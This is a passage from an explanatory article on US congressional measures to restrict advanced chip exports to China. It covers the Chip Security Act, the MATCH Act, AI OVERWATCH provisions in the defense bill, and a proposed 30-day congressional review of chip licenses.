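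Under that policy the ban would change little at first, but for 18 months neither Trump nor Lutnick could trade it away in talks with China. Moving BIS to another department would not have prevented that. The certifications are a weaker limit because Commerce would make them itself.

The other two bills deal with problems that any department in charge of export control would face. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after export. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, which would test how far the Dutch and Japanese ministries will go. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies like ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have banned such servicing outright.

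Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) listed a fourth bill, about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, that lawmakers were promoting in November. Faisal reports that the defense package now includes language on that subject inside the AI OVERWATCH Act.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on December 3, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. The sponsors had needed only his approval to attach the measures to the defense bill. The measures were not yet law, and congressional leaders expected to release the full defense package within days. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicted that Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it because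 he wants its military funding.

Industry can lobby Congress as well as Commerce. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, worked to remove an earlier Banks measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. The January 2026 rule on the H200 adopted some of that measure's main ideas.

The package would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, according to Faisal. If this works like the review of arms sales, Congress would need to pass a resolution that the president could veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way. Lawmakers would at least learn of a license before the chips left the country, and could question the Secretary of Commerce while there was still time to change the decision.
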